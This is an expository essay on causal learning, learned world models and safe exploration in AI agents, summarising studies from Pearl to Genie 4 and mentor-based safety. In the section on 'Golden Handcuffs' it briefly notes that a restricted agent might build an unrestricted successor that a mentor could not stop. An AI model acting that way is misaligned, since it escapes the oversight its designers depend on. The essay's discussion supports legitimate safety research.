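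However, *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) notes that the researchers had added the misleading input themselves. That paper studies a common natural form of the problem, in which an agent that can see its recent past learns to repeat its last action. Reinforcement learning is also vulnerable, at least when the reward comes from human judgements. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments on three robot tasks in which systems that learned a reward function from people's preferences mistook a correlated feature for what people wanted, even with large amounts of data.

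### What acting adds

An agent chooses its own actions, so their results are evidence about interventions. Pearl (2018) lists seven tasks that he considers beyond systems that learn only associations. An agent that learns by trial and error isn't limited in this way, at least for the effects of its own actions.

But an agent's trials intervene only on what it controls, so the effects of everything else remain confounded. The clinic's program could flag a million patients and receive the correct answer for each one without learning what the soap will do, because flagging changes neither skin nor infections. The hotel guest may notice that the pipes rattle whenever the water turns cold. Turning her handle won't tell her whether the rattling causes the cold water or her neighbour's shower causes both, because she can't make the pipes rattle or stop her neighbour from showering.

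An agent can sometimes learn more if the world changes by itself. Suppose a vaccine eliminates the infection. The share of patients with cracked skin will fall from 18% to 10% if infections crack the skin, and stay at 18% if they don't. The clinic could then learn whether infections crack the skin without running an experiment, provided it knew about the vaccine and nothing else affecting skin changed at the same time. Richens and Everitt make the same point about unlabelled data from a new setting. Varied experience can therefore reveal causes that more experience of the same kind can't.

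### Learning to experiment by reading about it

An agent can learn to choose informative trials without running any of its own. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) ask whether someone could learn to be a scientist from a textbook about past experiments.

Researchers built a world with five variables, A to E, whose causal links changed in every episode. An expert program first set each variable in turn to see what it affected, then used the results to make a target variable as large as possible. The agent learned only by imitating recordings of the expert. In all the recordings, D had no effect on E. The researchers then tested the agent in worlds where D strongly affected E. It ran the experiments, discovered the new link and used it, and its rewards were close to the best possible. Its choices matched the expert's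 much better than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had given the highest value.

In a version with ten variables, the agent received a cue about which five mattered. It learned to test only those five, even when it had never seen that set.

The team also tested Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text, on a game in which one hidden feature of an object determines the reward. They gave the model four worked examples in which that feature was always one of two, such as colour or shape. The model could then find out by experiment that a third feature, such as texture, determined the reward, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

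This narrows Pearl's argument that a system which only fits observed data can never get beyond association. Lampinen and colleagues reply that data an agent receives passively may still describe interventions, as scientific papers do. So an agent can learn from human text *how* to find causes, which counts against the idea that it has to learn everything from its own experience. But it still has to intervene when it meets a new system, because the text can't contain the results of those interventions. The researchers also expect active training to produce more robust strategies, and the causal systems they studied were small and simple.

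### Do language models design good experiments?

Language models are trained on many descriptions of experiments, and several studies from 2026 test whether they can design their own. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) used a machine that switches on when the right objects are on it. Two of four objects matter, and the machine needs either one of them (an "or" rule) or both (an "and" rule). The player starts with 32 possible explanations and chooses which objects to test and when to stop.

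The "and" rule is harder, because most tests leave the machine off. Under this rule, 69% of adults who chose their own tests identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched someone else's tests. Another group proposed tests but saw the results of other people's tests, and only 12% succeeded. Choosing a test therefore seems to help only if the learner sees its result.

GPT-5 found both the objects and the rule in 22 of 24 "and" trials, while the weakest model, deepseek-chat, did so in one. The paper emphasises that even strong models generally fell short of the top human players, whom it defines as people who made no mistakes, so this comparison means little. Two thirds of all the adults who chose their own tests solved the "and" rule completely, compared with 92% for GPT-5. GPT-5 also used slightly fewer tests in its successful trials than successful adults did.

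Causes are harder to identify in larger systems. In *CausaLab*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models study an imaginary crystal and then predict the frequency of another crystal that obeyed the same hidden equations. They also scored the causal links each model proposed from 0 to 1, deducting for missed or invented links. With six variables and only recorded observations, GPT-5.2 predicted the frequency correctly 92% of the time but scored 0.47 on the links. When it could also intervene, its accuracy fell to 80% while its score on the links rose to 0.80. Correct predictions in familiar conditions are therefore poor evidence that an agent understands the causes.

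Models also stopped experimenting too soon. They used only about half of their permitted interventions, whether they succeeded or failed. The failed attempts usually ended with a theory that contradicted the model's own data. Asking GPT-5-mini to check its theory against its data before answering raised its accuracy on four-variable problems from 48% to 60%.

*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen newer and older models on finding the direct causes of an outcome with a limited budget. If A affects B and B affects the outcome, changing A changes the outcome even though A isn't a direct cause. To discover that A is only an indirect cause, an agent has to run a controlled experiment, changing A while holding B fixed.

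Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 problems when the researchers supplied data from controlled experiments, and in 9 when they supplied the same amount of data from uncontrolled experiments. When it had to collect its own data, a budget 125 times larger raised its success rate from 17% to 78%, but it still ran hardly any controlled experiments. Liu and colleagues attribute 94.5% of the models' errors to poor experiments rather than poor inference. That figure probably overstates the gap between the two, since a model that never tests a possible cause has no result to misinterpret.

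Three models that had never run controlled experiments unprompted did so when given a written five-step procedure, and they then solved 87%, 73% and 40% of the problems. GPT-6 Astra, which also did well on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, ran such experiments without being told to and solved every problem in its set. So weak experimental design isn't a fixed limit of language models.

In these problems the agent can observe every relevant variable, which removes the hardest part of finding causes in the real world. Good statistics on observations can then often replace a controlled experiment, which may be why the larger budget helped so much. Statistics may not be enough when two variables share a hidden cause. In one version of CausaLab, Yang and colleagues made the frequency depend partly on a disturbance that the agent could neither see nor control, and GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell from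 48% to between 26% and 40%.

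## Do learned world models stay accurate outside their training data?

A program can predict a system's behaviour well without any model of how the system works. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column can hold 1,000 discs, a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because the columns are hardly ever full. A test that only counted legal moves would make the program appear to have almost mastered the game.

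The training data may contain few or no situations in which a wrong model's predictions differ from the right model's, so researchers have to create such situations to find its errors.

### A map with impossible streets

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers to give directions in Manhattan. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides, worked out routes between them on a map with 4,580 intersections, and wrote each route as a list of compass directions. They trained the transformers only to predict the next direction in a list, without giving them the map. One transformer trained on the shortest routes, another on routes that would be shortest if the street lengths were slightly different, to mimic traffic, and a third on random routes.

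On trips between new pairs of places, 96% to 99% of the networks' routes were possible to drive, and the network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest one 97% of the time. The researchers could also identify the taxi's current intersection from the networks' internal activity in more than 90% of cases.

They then ran two stricter tests. The compression test uses two routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination, and checks whether the network allows the same onward routes after both. It should, because the streets ahead don't depend on how the taxi got there. The distinction test uses two different situations and checks whether the network identifies the onward routes that are possible in only one of them. The table gives scores out of 100.

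| Trained on | Next direction is legal | Compression | Distinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 100 | 10 | 20 |
| Shortest routes with varied street lengths | 100 | 5 | 24 |
| Random routes | 100 | 50 | 100 |

The researchers also reconstructed a map from the last network's routes, adding false streets only when no real ones fitted. The map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would have to be flyovers. Occasional random errors don't explain this, because a map reconstructed from correct routes, with random errors added at the network's error rate, looked much more like Manhattan.

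Finally, they added detours. At each turn, with a certain probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal one, and the network had to continue from there. The table shows the percentage of trips on which the network still produced a valid route.

| Trained on | No detours | 1% per turn | 10% per turn | 75% per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 |
| Shortest routes with varied street lengths | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 |
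| Random routes | 99 | 99 | 100 | 74 |

The first two networks failed when they had to take detours, but the network with the impossible map handled them well. An incoherent model can therefore still be robust to some kinds of change. The most likely reason is that this network trained on random routes, which put it in many kinds of awkward position. It also trained on far more routes than the others, but that is probably not the main reason, because the second network trained on ten times as many routes as the first and did no better.

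Tests with the board game Othello showed the same pattern. When researchers interfered with the moves, a network trained on artificial games kept playing almost perfectly, while one trained on championship games failed immediately. Like the robot tests that compared practice with imitation, these results favour trial and error over copying experts.

### Accurate orbits without gravity

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that the planets move in ellipses, which let him predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applied to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that matches Kepler at predicting orbits has also discovered Newton's law.

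A transformer trained on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems accurately predicted planets' positions in solar systems it had never seen. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in those positions.

To find out what the network had learned, they developed an inductive-bias probe. It fine-tunes copies of a network on many small, artificial datasets and examines how each copy extrapolates. A simple case is a counter that starts on the first of five squares in a row. The moves "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both take it to the second square. The researchers label each square 0 or 1 at random, show a copy of the network 100 labelled sequences of moves, and ask it to label others. They repeat this with new random labels. A network that keeps track of the square should always give those two sequences the same label. The probe measures

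$$P(\text{same label} \mid \text{same square}) \quad\text{and}\quad P(\text{different labels} \mid \text{different squares}),$$

rescaled so that 0 means the network has no information and 1 is perfect. A transformer that always predicted legal moves scored only 0.48 and 0.68.

For the orbits, the labels were simple functions of masses, relative positions and relative velocities, the quantities that matter in Newton's theory. The network often made similar predictions when these quantities were very different, and different predictions when they were nearly the same.

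The researchers then fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of gravity and had a program search for a formula that matched its answers. Newton's law is

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between them. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, all wrong. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, in which the distance makes no difference at all. A much simpler method recovered Newton's law from all five samples when the researchers gave it the true masses, positions and velocities.

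The researchers also ran a small test on three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). They gave each model a planet's positions and ten values of the force, without saying that these were forces, and asked it to fill in the rest. Most of the answers were poor, although the models had surely read about Newton's law. This suggests that knowing a law from text doesn't guarantee recognising where it applies. But the test covered only five solar systems, and newer models may do better.

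When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned an Othello network to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places but produced a board with the right set of legal moves. This suggests that the network had learned only as much about the board as its training task required. An agent that practises one task could end up with a similarly narrow model.

### Why the network missed the law

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) found that part of the problem was how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 numbered bins and given each bin a random code, so at the start of training, bin 100 was no closer to bin 101 than to bin 5,000. The network only partly learned which bins were neighbours, and without reliable distances it couldn't work out a force that depends on distance.

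Liu and colleagues gave a network ordinary coordinates instead. They also added noise to its training inputs, so that it learned to correct small errors before they built up. When this network was given the last 100 positions, it learned a model like Kepler's, and its internal activity encoded the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less accurately. When it was given only the last two positions, it encoded the force almost perfectly instead.

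The ellipse-fitting network made the better predictions because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise, so training for accuracy on familiar orbits would favour it over the force-based network. But if a passing star pulled a planet off its ellipse, a rule about ellipses would fail, while a rule about forces would still work once it included the new star. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based network would cope better with such cases. They also chose two positions because they already knew that Newton's laws need exactly two, which an agent facing an unknown system would not know.

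### Physics in video models

Video generators learn from far richer data than networks trained on coordinates, so they might pick up physical laws that those networks miss. Kang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model?* They trained video models on simulated clips of simple shapes that moved, fell or collided, so they knew exactly what the training data covered. The models' predictions were almost perfect for sizes and speeds within the training range. The models improved steadily on new combinations of familiar elements as training covered more combinations. They failed on sizes and speeds outside the training range, and neither a larger model nor more data fixed this.

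Kang and colleagues concluded that the models imitate the most similar training example instead of applying a general rule. Colour had the most influence on which example the models imitated, followed by size, speed and then shape. A moving object could therefore change shape to match a training example of the same colour.

The video models of 2025 and 2026 are much larger and produce far more realistic video. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), they capture regularities that go with physical behaviour, for example that objects generally fall and liquids flow, but nothing in them enforces physical laws. Kang and colleagues' results suggest that scale helps mainly by bringing more situations within the range of the training data. This wider coverage is useful and may be enough for many purposes, but it isn't the same as learning the physical laws.

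Accuracy outside the training data is also hard to test. Outsiders rarely know what a commercial model was trained on, so they can't tell whether it extrapolated a correct prediction or memorized it. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that if an apple falls in a generated video, the model may have predicted the fall from the scene or simply followed a text prompt that mentioned falling. The survey leaves open whether watching video can ever be enough to learn a true model of the world, or whether an agent must act in the world to learn one.

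### Exploring first, answering later

In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) test the world models that an agent builds by acting. They compare the agent to someone who cooks regularly in the same kitchen and can judge from the steam how long a covered pot still needs, notice that someone has moved the knives, and plan a series of recipes. An ordinary reward would measure only whether dinner was ready, not these abilities.

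The WorldTest protocol has two stages. The agent first explores an environment without any reward and can restart it any number of times. It knows what type of task will follow but not the details. It then enters a modified version of the environment and has to achieve a stated objective. The test scores only the agent's behaviour, so it works for people and for any kind of AI system.

AutumnBench applies this protocol to 43 small grid worlds with three tasks each. In the first, the agent fills in hidden parts of the last picture in a sequence. In the second, the rules change at some point, and the agent has to report when something first happened that the old rules didn't predict. In the third, the agent plans actions to reach a given arrangement. The second task is the most like the situation of the hotel guest whose pipes a plumber has swapped, since she needs to notice quickly that her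 old model no longer applies.

Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five leading AI models, and people did substantially better. The researchers attribute the gap to how the models explored and revised their beliefs. This fits the studies of causal experiments, in which language models stopped testing too soon and kept theories that contradicted their own data.

The gap may have narrowed since, given how much the best scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose during 2026. But an agent can win those games without having to notice that the rules have changed, so high scores don't prove that the gap has narrowed.

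### Generating events that nobody recorded

Companies already use learned world models to simulate situations they lack data on. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, for example, generated the cities where SIMA 2 practised. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) report in *Genie 3* that the model works from a written description, runs in real time at 24 frames a second and stays consistent for a few minutes.

Users can also change a world while it is running by typing an event. *Genie 3*, a keynote abstract from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, claims that this lets them model counterfactuals. That uses the term loosely, since answering a counterfactual question requires modeling the right causes. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes Genie's output as samples from a learned distribution of possible futures. A user who types "a tree falls across the road" sees a plausible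 outcome, which may not be what would actually happen.

In February 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo adopted the Waymo World Model, which it had adapted from Genie 3. The model generates driving scenes that cars rarely or never encounter, such as a tornado, an elephant on the road, or snow on the Golden Gate Bridge. It produces lidar readings (distance measurements made with lasers) as well as pictures, and can turn a dashcam video into a simulation. Engineers can specify the car's actions, the road layout, the behaviour of other vehicles, and conditions such as the weather.

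Engineers can check a model's predictions about common events against thousands of recordings, but they have almost no recordings of rare events such as an elephant on a motorway. Suppose the model predicts that an elephant charges the car in 1% of encounters, while the true figure is 10%. Even if the company collected 20 recordings, there would be a 12% chance that none of them showed a charge, and the mistake could go unnoticed.

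Some indirect checks are possible:

- Engineers can check the parts separately. Wildlife footage shows how fast elephants move, and a test track shows how the car brakes on a wet road. But neither shows how an elephant reacts to a braking car.
- They can remove a recorded kind of event, such as fallen trees, from the training data, then compare the model's fallen trees with the real recordings. This measures how well the model extrapolates, though only to events about as unusual as the ones they removed.
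- They can stage some events, for instance by pulling a dummy across a closed road.

How accurate a generated scene must be depends on its use. Generated scenes are better for finding weaknesses than for proving safety. If the simulated car hits the elephant, engineers can look for the cause, and a fault in the car's software is worth fixing even if the scene was slightly unrealistic. If the car avoids the elephant, they learn much less, because a real elephant might behave differently. Training on generated scenes is riskier than testing with them, as Kieto's battle game showed.

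Google DeepMind announced a successor, Genie 4, in October 2026. *Genie 4* describes early robotics experiments in which a Gemini model writes a step-by-step plan and Genie simulates the robot carrying it out. It also lists three limits: details and objects can drift over time, interactions between several independent agents remain hard to model, and sessions last only a few minutes. The difficulty with modeling several agents is especially serious for driving, where most dangers come from other road users.

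### Flawed models can still be useful

A model can help in an unfamiliar situation without being right about everything because, as Zhu notes, it needs to capture only the properties that matter for its purpose. Vafa and colleagues' own results support this. They gave their Othello networks new tasks, such as identifying which colour had more pieces on the board. A transformer that had first learned to predict moves was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one that learned the new task from scratch. Networks with better structure, as measured by the inductive-bias probe, also tended to do better on the new tasks.

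Assran, Bardes and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained a world model, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of internet video. It learned to predict missing parts of each video as a compact code instead of as pixels. They then trained it on less than 62 hours of robot recordings to predict the effects of a robot arm's actions.

Meta's researchers used the model to control robot arms in two laboratories from which it had no data. The robot is given a picture of the goal and uses the model to predict the results of various sequences of actions. It picks the sequence whose predicted result is closest to the picture, and replans after each action. Meta reported that the robot succeeded in 65% to 80% of attempts to pick up unfamiliar objects and put them in the right place, without any reward or practice in those laboratories.

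The robot did succeed in new surroundings, as one would expect if broad training makes fewer situations truly unfamiliar. But the physics was ordinary, the tasks were short, and the robot recordings used in training included the same type of arm. For picking and placing, people also supplied pictures of intermediate stages. The model learned from people's internet videos and from recordings of robot arms that people steered by hand or remote control, not from the robot's own trial and error.

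## How can an agent handle dangers it cannot learn about by trying?

An agent can't collect some data for itself, because collecting it would destroy the agent. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, reduce the problem to a choice they call "Heaven or Hell". One action brings high reward forever, the other brings low reward forever, and the agent has no way to tell which is which. Trying one would reveal the answer, but too late for the agent to use it.

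Learning theorists usually require only that an agent's regret per step shrink towards zero, so an agent can make many mistakes if it does well for long enough afterwards. That is a poor standard for a self-driving car, because no amount of good driving makes up for a fatal crash. Plaut and colleagues find that theorists get around this problem by assuming that every mistake is recoverable, giving the agent enough knowledge beforehand, or letting it ask for help. Games satisfy the first assumption because they can be restarted. Other theorists judge an agent only by how well it does from whatever situation it has reached, so an agent trapped where every action is equally bad still counts as a success.

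### Exploring everything is fatal

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, show that even this lenient standard can doom an agent. They call an agent asymptotically optimal if, in every environment $\nu$ that a computer could in principle simulate,

$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) \to 0,$$

where $h_{<t}$ is the agent's history so far, $V^\pi_\nu$ is the value of its policy and $V^*_\nu$ is the best value still available from its present position.

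Cohen and colleagues prove that for such an agent, any event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. "Inaccessible" means that, after some time, the agent no longer meets recognisable situations in which it could give the event even a small fixed chance of happening. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation. They point out that staff at mental hospitals know a patient can do serious harm with just a pen, so an agent with no access to anything that dangerous can't do much at all.

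The proof shows that the agent must keep trying everything. Suppose it presses a red button three times and then never again. In some possible world that matches everything the agent has seen, a fourth press brings the maximum reward forever. The agent is guaranteed to become optimal in that world too, and it can't tell that world from its own, so it has to press again. The same argument applies to the fifth press, and to every other course of action in every situation that keeps coming up. If each press has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, 1,000 presses will almost certainly destroy it.

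The theorem assumes that the real world contains no "heaven", meaning no course of action whose value approaches the maximum. An agent in heaven could stop exploring because it would have nothing better to find. But the three best-known asymptotically optimal agents keep trying everything even when this assumption is false.

One option is to give up the guarantee. AIXI, an idealised agent that weighs all computable worlds by their probability, may stop exploring when it expects to lose more than it would gain. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which a safe action always gives half a point, while another gives nothing until some unknown moment, which may never come, and one point from then on. The agent should try the uncertain action early. If it tries at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that the action will ever give a point is only about 1%, and another try gives up more reward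 than it is likely to gain. One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and although it bothered him that he could never find out, he was right not to try.

The theorem shows that an agent will not survive if it insists on testing everything before ruling it out. I don't think this is a general argument against learning from experience. The no-free-lunch results already showed that a learner needs assumptions to do well, and where trying something can be fatal, it also needs them to survive.

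### What a thousand safe trials prove

An agent may also take a dangerous action many times without finding out that it is dangerous. Suppose a robot has carried hot oil across a kitchen 1,000 times without an accident. The highest risk per trip that is still compatible with this record, at the usual 95% confidence, is the $p$ that solves

$$(1-p)^{1000} = 0.05,$$

which is about 0.3%. A quick way to get this figure is to divide 3 by the number of trials.

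If the risk is 0.3% per trip, the pessimistic end of the range, the robot had only a 5% chance of completing its first 1,000 trips safely. It has the same chance of completing the next 1,000 safely, so the chance of at least one accident is 95%. Someone who initially thought every level of risk equally likely would now put the chance of an accident in the next 1,000 trips at about 50%.

The robot would need about three million accident-free trips to support a claim that the risk of an accident is below one in a million per trip. Those trips would also have to resemble future ones, so they would not support the claim for novel situations, which matter most here.

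The agent has the same problem. If the true risk is 0.1% per trip, 37% of robots will finish 1,000 trips without an accident, and nothing in their rewards will distinguish the trip from a safe one. The theorem about world models showed that an agent can do well at long tasks without knowing about rare consequences, so good performance doesn't show that the agent knows the risk. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, note that an agent observes only whether a catastrophe happened, never how likely it was. The robot can learn from near misses, such as spilling some oil on 30 trips, but it still doesn't know how often a spill turns into a fire.

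### Noticing that a situation is unfamiliar

An agent that can't test for danger might at least notice when it is outside its experience. Researchers mostly use three methods.

An ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. Training makes their predictions match where there was plenty of data but not elsewhere, so differing predictions are a sign that the input is unfamiliar. The drawback is that training several networks takes more computation than training one.

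Dropout sampling imitates an ensemble with a single network. The agent runs the network many times on the same input, switching off a random share of its units each time, and measures how much the answers vary.

A density estimate measures how common similar inputs were in training. A simple version is the distance to the nearest input the agent has seen.

Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues (2026), in *When to ASK*, use dropout and separate two kinds of uncertainty. Let $p_i(a)$ be the probability that run $i$ gives to action $a$, and $\bar p(a)$ the average over $N$ runs. Then

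$$U_e = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_a p_i(a)\log\frac{p_i(a)}{\bar p(a)}, \qquad U_a = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_a p_i(a)\log p_i(a).$$

$U_e$ measures how much the runs' predictions differ, which should reflect a lack of experience. $U_a$ measures how evenly each run spreads its probability across the options, which should reflect real ambiguity. If half the runs give left a probability of 100% and half give right 100%, $U_e$ is 0.69 and $U_a$ is 0. If every run gives each direction 50%, $U_e$ is 0 and $U_a$ is 0.69, which may just mean that both routes are equally good.

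All these methods can report confidence in a wrong answer. In the hotel with the swapped pipes, the shower looks the same as it did yesterday, so its density is high, and an ensemble of five guests with the same past would all turn the handle the wrong way. Even when an input is new, the members of an ensemble can extrapolate in the same wrong direction because they share their training data and usually their design.

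A good measure of similarity has to reflect which differences matter, and an agent in a new situation may not know which ones do. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, one 3 mm wide and the other 3.1 mm. If the risk of cancer jumps just above 3 mm, an agent that compares the spots by size will wrongly treat them as nearly the same. The opposite mistake, treating a harmless difference as important, is also common. For example, new wallpaper makes every image of a room unfamiliar without making the room more dangerous.

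### Consulting a language model on a frozen lake

Monteiro and colleagues used these uncertainty estimates to decide when an agent should consult a language model. At each step, their method, ASK, runs an ordinary trained policy 100 times with dropout and adds $U_e$ and $U_a$. If the total exceeds a threshold, ASK prompts a Qwen language model and follows its answer. The prompt describes the positions of the agent and the goal, nearby squares, and the policy's suggested action, with instructions to avoid unsafe squares and move towards the goal.

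The test was FrozenLake, a game that ends if the agent falls through a hole. ASK brought no real improvement on new maps of the same size as the training maps. The policy alone scored 0.93 on 6×6 maps and 0.79 on 8×8 maps, and adding most of the language models hardly changed these scores. ASK consulted the two largest models on 24% to 58% of steps, and they almost always repeated the policy's suggestion. So the policy was often uncertain even when its suggested move was fine.

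The results were very different when a policy trained on 8×8 maps had to cross smaller ones. The table shows the average reward over 100 attempts, with 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for anything else. Language model sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Map | Policy alone | With 1.5B | With 7B | With 32B | With 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 5×5 | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
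| 6×6 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| 7×7 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.68 |

With a large enough adviser, an agent that had been helpless in an unfamiliar setting usually succeeded. But in these tests ASK consulted the language model on every step. The uncertainty estimate detected that the maps were unfamiliar but didn't distinguish difficult steps from easier ones, so the language model was effectively in control throughout. Monteiro and colleagues argue that neither the policy nor the language model works alone, but their results for language models without a policy come from the same-size maps, so they don't establish this for the smaller maps.

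In validation runs on 7×7 maps, the uncertainty estimate never reached the chosen threshold with five of the seven language models, so ASK requested no advice and the agent never reached the goal. If the threshold is too high, an agent is treated as confident however badly it is doing.

The scores also don't distinguish dangerous agents from incompetent ones. Every test attempt with the 7B model lasted 61 steps, so the agent apparently never fell into a hole and wandered until time ran out. With the 1.5B model, attempts on 4×4 maps lasted about 7 steps on average and most failed, which means the agent usually fell in. The 1.5B model still scored higher, even though the 7B model was much safer. A safety test would have to count falls separately.

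### Assuming the worst

An agent can also avoid unfamiliar actions and situations. This approach, called pessimism, is standard in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data and can't try anything. Without pessimism, the agent tends to choose actions missing from the data because it overestimates their value, much as a planner tends to choose plans that its model wrongly rates as good. The agent can't correct these errors because it can't try the actions and see what happens.

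MOPO, a method from 2020, trains an ensemble of world models on the recordings and subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the predicted reward, $u$ estimates how wrong the model could be about action $a$ in state $s$, and $\lambda$ sets how cautious the agent is. Suppose a delivery robot can take a road or a short cut across a field. It has many recordings of the road, which has a predicted reward of 6 and an uncertainty of 0.1. It has no recordings of the field, which has a predicted reward of 9 and an uncertainty of 2. If $\lambda$ is 2, the road scores 5.8 and the field 5, so the robot takes the road. If $\lambda$ is 1, the road scores 5.9 and the field 7, so it takes the field.

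Conservative Q-learning (CQL), also from 2020, needs no world model. As it learns the values of actions, it lowers them for actions in general and raises them for actions in the recordings, so an action keeps a high value only if the data support it.

The penalty also makes the agent avoid some good actions. If the field is firm and empty, the cautious robot loses 3 points on every trip and never learns that the field is safe. Its designers can't work out the right $\lambda$ from the recordings, because it depends on what happens in the field. The penalty also depends on the uncertainty estimate, so it offers little protection where the models all make the same wrong prediction. And it doesn't protect against a rare danger in a familiar action. If the road floods once in 10,000 trips and the recordings contain 1,000 dry ones, the road looks both good and well understood.

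Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, apply pessimism to an agent that keeps acting and learning. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it starts out believing that a reward of $-L$ is also possible, where $L$ is large. Once it is used to good rewards, it has little to gain from anything new and a great deal to lose. If it gives probability $p$ to a disaster that brings $-L$ for ever, the value it expects is at most

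$$1-(L+1)\,p.$$

A trusted mentor takes over when the expected value falls to −1 or lower. With $L$ = 999, this happens by the time $p$ reaches 0.2%.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor, while handing over control less and less often. They also prove that if $L$ is large enough, the agent's own policy never causes a simple kind of event before a mentor has caused one. A kind of event is simple if a short program could recognise it, and each extra bit of program length doubles the $L$ required.

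This protection also has drawbacks. The agent treats good and bad novelty alike, so it can't be the first to achieve something if none of its mentors can. It is also a mathematical ideal that no computer can run exactly, and nobody has yet tested a practical version. Ebtekar and Cohen add that the agent might build a successor without the same restrictions, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

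### Asking someone who knows

Plaut, Zhu and Russell worked out when asking for help can keep an agent safe. In their model, the agent sees a situation at each step and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. If $\mu_t$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step $t$, given that none has happened yet, the chance of avoiding it throughout is the product

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t.$$

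This is a strict standard. Even among the robots with a 0.1% risk per trip, most had an accident within 1,000 trips.

Their first result is that if the agent asks for help on a share of steps that shrinks toward zero, then in the worst case it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions. In each region one of two actions is safe, and knowing which one doesn't help the agent choose in the next region. An agent that seldom asks has to guess in most regions and is wrong about half the time. Each wrong guess adds only a small risk, but over enough steps these risks make a catastrophe almost certain.

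The positive result needs two assumptions. The mentor's policy has to come from a known class that is simple enough to learn, and advice has to carry over to similar situations. If $\pi^m(x)$ is what the mentor does in situation $x$, then for any other situation $x'$,

$$|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))| \le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

In this formula, $L$ limits how quickly advice becomes less reliable as situations become less alike. The agent asks the mentor at random moments in order to learn the mentor's policy. It also asks whenever the present situation is too different from every earlier one in which the mentor recommended the action it is about to take. As the period grows longer, the agent's total extra risk compared with the mentor's approaches zero, and so does the share of steps on which it asks.

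The mentor only has to know something safe to do now, and doesn't need to list the dangers, explain them or know the best action. Cohen and colleagues distinguish between a mentor who acts and one who vetoes. A pilot may never perform some disastrous sequence of control movements simply because it is complicated and strange, yet might not recognise it as disastrous if an agent began it. In that case it is safer for the pilot to fly than to watch the agent and veto its actions. But if the mentor can reliably spot dangerous actions, a veto interferes less with the agent's work.

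The agent might have to ask too many questions. Plaut and colleagues guarantee that the number of questions grows no faster than about $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The 2025 paper lowers this limit to about $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. The table shows how many times longer the agent has to operate to halve the guaranteed limit on the share of steps where it asks a question, ignoring constants and logarithms.

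| Dimensions | 2024 result | 2025 result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 16 |
| 10 | 4.4 trillion | 4.2 million |

A camera image has thousands of dimensions, so the guarantee is useful in practice only if a few of them capture everything that matters. These limits are for the worst case, and an agent may need to ask far fewer questions. In a small experiment, Cohen and colleagues placed an agent called Mentee on a 10×10 grid where about a fifth of the squares were permanent traps. Its mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 6.7% of steps and collected more reward than the mentor or three agents that explored for themselves.

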